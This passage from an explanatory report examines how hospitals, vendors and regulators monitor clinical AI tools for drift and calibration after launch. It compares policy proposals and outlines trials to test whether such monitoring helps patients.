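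The figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor for drift, because a hospital could answer yes after a single check following launch. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, and 18% of respondents did not know whether anyone had checked the models after launch. Three quarters of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. Extra reviewers can catch more errors, but each may assume that another is doing the checking.

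Hospitals have since adopted language models faster than researchers have measured how hospitals check them. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, mostly as scribes, but the survey did not cover testing. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. Scribes have therefore spread to many of the hospitals that were least likely to monitor their risk scores.

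TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health care leaders in mid-2026. Of the organisations that used outside vendors' tools, 92% evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated place to run tests. Some leaders used "validation" to mean measuring accuracy and drift, while others meant confirming that a workflow ran properly. Eleven of the 27 said a lack of money, time or skilled staff was an obstacle.

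Clinicians often have no defined role once a system is live. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 guidance documents on decision support and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) cites a review, without naming it, in which none of 12 studies described a formal system for continuing clinician oversight. The headline overstates this finding, since a study may not report oversight that took place.

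### The load at two large health systems

Inova Health, in Virginia, uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. At that rate, the total would double in about six months. Staff used to track the tools in spreadsheets and Word documents, and each vendor's performance report covered only its own product.

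Inova now uses a monitoring platform from the company Signal 1. At first, staff chose the data connections and measures for each tool from scratch. They now start from standard sets, which Inova's chief AI officer says cover about 95% of what a tool usually needs. Bringing tools into monitoring took six to eight weeks. If each tool takes that long, Inova would have about 17 to 22 tools waiting at any time.

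Mount Sinai, in New York, has more than 100 AI applications and built about a third of them itself. Its assurance lab, a dedicated team, tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards. For a single tool, staff may have to map the workflow, design and run the tests, and set up monitoring. Mount Sinai is trying Signal 1's platform on a few tools to see whether it saves time without lowering standards. Inova helped develop the platform, so its account is partly that of a business partner. Neither health system gives figures for cost or for faults found.

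### What each party holds

| Party | What it holds | What fails if it does not share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its version history and details of its training data | The hospital cannot tell whether an update caused a fall in performance, replay an old case on the right version or compare its patients with those in the training data |
| Hospital | Patients' outcomes, local data feeds and what staff did after each output | The vendor cannot calculate calibration, sensitivity or PPV, or tell a missed alert from an ignored one |
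| Regulator | Incident reports from many hospitals and the evidence submitted for authorisation | Hospitals and vendors may treat a widespread fault as a local one |

For example, a hospital sees its sepsis alerts double in a week. It can rule out a change in its patients, but it can't tell whether the vendor updated the model without announcing it. The vendor did update the model, but doesn't know that the extra alerts are false. Either could find the fault in an afternoon if it had the other's records.

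Closed products also limit which methods a hospital can use. Fang and colleagues point out that nearly all techniques for estimating an image-reading model's confidence in real time need its training data, weights or intermediate outputs, which vendors rarely provide. Their own monitor needs none of these, but someone has to build and maintain its five models.

The American Hospital Association (2025), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, wants vendors to be responsible for the continuing accuracy of their products. It asks for standards that set performance measures, thresholds for further investigation and a duty to tell users how the product is performing. Its members would gain from this, since the work would otherwise fall to them. But a vendor can't meet such standards without outcome data from hospitals, so contracts between them have to require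 both to share information.

The association also wants to exempt decision support that clinicians can review independently, partly because hospitals build some of these tools to use for only a few months. The exemption is reasonable for short-lived tools with little potential for harm, but if it also covered widely used sepsis scores, it would exempt the kind of tool with the best-documented failure in the field.

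### Why gradual decline never becomes an incident

The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports in MAUDE for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

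A badly calibrated model can harm many patients without producing a reportable event. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% risk of a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This isn't a malfunction, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If the device gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but no individual case shows this. Individual cases don't show drift either. The database has no category for a change in patients or a slow fall in accuracy, and doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it rather than report it.

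The reports that do exist are hard to interpret. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Two reports recorded deaths, but the text of both indicated that the device was not to blame. The database also doesn't record how often each device is used, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. In Babic and colleagues' breakdown, the four largest product categories account for 776 reports, or 82%, which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. Reports about AI devices may therefore be no more concentrated than reports about other devices, for which the study gives about 85%.

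*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, a lower rate than for non-AI devices. AI devices could cause less harm, or people could be less likely to notice harm from them, so the lack of reports for the remaining AI devices does not show that they are safe.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check performance across groups of patients. This would move the search for faults from single cases to whole populations. Manufacturers would still need outcome data from hospitals, because a hospital's mix of patients can change without the manufacturer knowing.

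### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has so far asked questions instead of setting requirements. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI devices in use, what should trigger a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It lists possible checks after launch, including repeating the original benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of output and monitoring for drift. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks who should do this work, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That would be risky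 if the monitoring relied on incident reports alone. The paper is not binding, and comments closed on 19 October.

Afdideh and colleagues explain that the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after sale and to show that the balance of benefit and risk remains acceptable.

### How much monitoring to require

Advocates of monitoring every device argue that nobody can know in advance which ones will drift. AMIA (2025), the professional body for US health informatics specialists, says continuous drift monitoring should be standard practice, with audit trails, set triggers for retesting and results shared between institutions. Its 5,500 members include many of the people hospitals would hire to do this work. Fang and colleagues, who developed the method they promote in their brief, want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring.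 Neither document estimates the cost of monitoring.

Device makers oppose a new system. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, and the manufacturer Olympus, who all say existing quality rules are enough. Those rules already require companies to handle complaints and correct faults, and a second set could duplicate the work. Device makers would also bear much of the cost of new rules. Relying on complaints leaves the same gap as the incident database, because a complaint usually starts with someone noticing a problem in a particular case. Olympus also says manufacturers study device logs, but they cannot tell whether a risk score is right from logs that don't include outcomes.

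A third proposal is to monitor only some devices. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) warns that hospitals will not adopt monitoring widely if it costs too much or burdens their staff. The institute, a think tank that promotes private-sector health reform, would concentrate monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. Some would periodically undergo the manufacturer's original tests again, less often if the results stayed stable. For others, hospitals would pool data on errors and outcomes in a shared registry.

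The weakness is that Paragon Health Institute defines a device as "unpredictable" only if it can give different outputs for the same input. A fixed logistic regression never does, so this monitoring would not cover the first Epic Sepsis Model, although the paper cites that model as a notorious failure. Repeating the original tests would not help either, because a fixed model would get the same results however much the hospital's patients had changed.

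Sharing the work of checking AI models would spread the cost. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has planned a national registry in which health systems report results for each model using the same measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. CHAI would run the registry, and its 11 founding health systems, including Mount Sinai and Stanford Medicine, are mostly large institutions with their own experts. Vendors get a "stamp of approval" for filling in a model's description correctly, and buyers could mistake that stamp for proof that the model works.

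Small hospitals need pooled data even if they can afford an analyst. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year could need almost seven years to collect enough sepsis cases for a calibration curve.

The best policy is probably to run automated checks of inputs and outputs on every tool, and full reviews of outcomes where an error could do serious harm. In a hypothetical health system with 100 tools, the automated checks take an hour of staff time per tool each month, and a full review takes 20 hours. Doing both for every tool would take 2,100 hours a month, or about 13 full-time staff. Limiting full reviews to the 15 most dangerous tools would cut the total to 400 hours, or two or three staff. An alarm from the automated checks could then trigger a full review of any other tool.

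### Does any of this help patients?

Very little evidence links calibration, audit trails or monitoring to patients' outcomes. Even the devices themselves have rarely been tested for their effect on outcomes. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous. The COMPOSER study measured deaths but could not isolate the effect of any one safeguard.

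The case for these methods is therefore mostly indirect. Inaccurate risk estimates lead doctors to treat the wrong patients, so correcting them should help. But doctors may ignore the corrected estimates, recalibrating on too few patients may make them less accurate, and monitoring the model takes staff away from other work.

The obvious trial would randomly assign hospitals to monitor a sepsis model or carry on as usual, then compare deaths. It would have to be enormous, because monitoring helps only where something goes wrong. Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis die, the model drifts at one hospital in four, the drift raises mortality there by 1 percentage point, and monitoring prevents half of that harm. Average mortality would fall by 0.125 points (0.25 × 1 × 0.5). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d from a starting rate p, each group needs about

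n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

patients. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.00125, that is about 900,000 patients with sepsis in each group.

Two smaller trials could answer most of the question. In the first, researchers would plant faults, such as a changed unit or a shift in prevalence, in a copy of each hospital's data that no clinician uses for care. They would randomly assign hospitals to a monitoring programme or their usual practice, and measure how quickly each team found the fault and whether it chose the right repair. Giving only half the teams a full audit trail would also test whether the records help.

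The second trial would test recalibration on patients. In hospitals where a sepsis model understates risk, researchers would randomly assign wards to the original or the recalibrated scores, with the same alert threshold. The main outcome would be the share of patients with sepsis who receive timely antibiotics. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 patients per group if their outcomes were independent. But patients on the same ward tend to receive similar care, so with 100 patients per ward and a within-ward correlation of 0.02, the trial would need about 4,700 per group.

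Reviewers who do not know which group each patient was in should decide who had sepsis, because alerts can influence the diagnosis. The trial should also count deaths, unnecessary antibiotics and staff hours, because recalibration would raise the number of alerts as well as the number of patients treated in time. An independent committee would need the power to stop the trial. Any hospital whose model was plainly dangerous should correct it at once instead of taking part.
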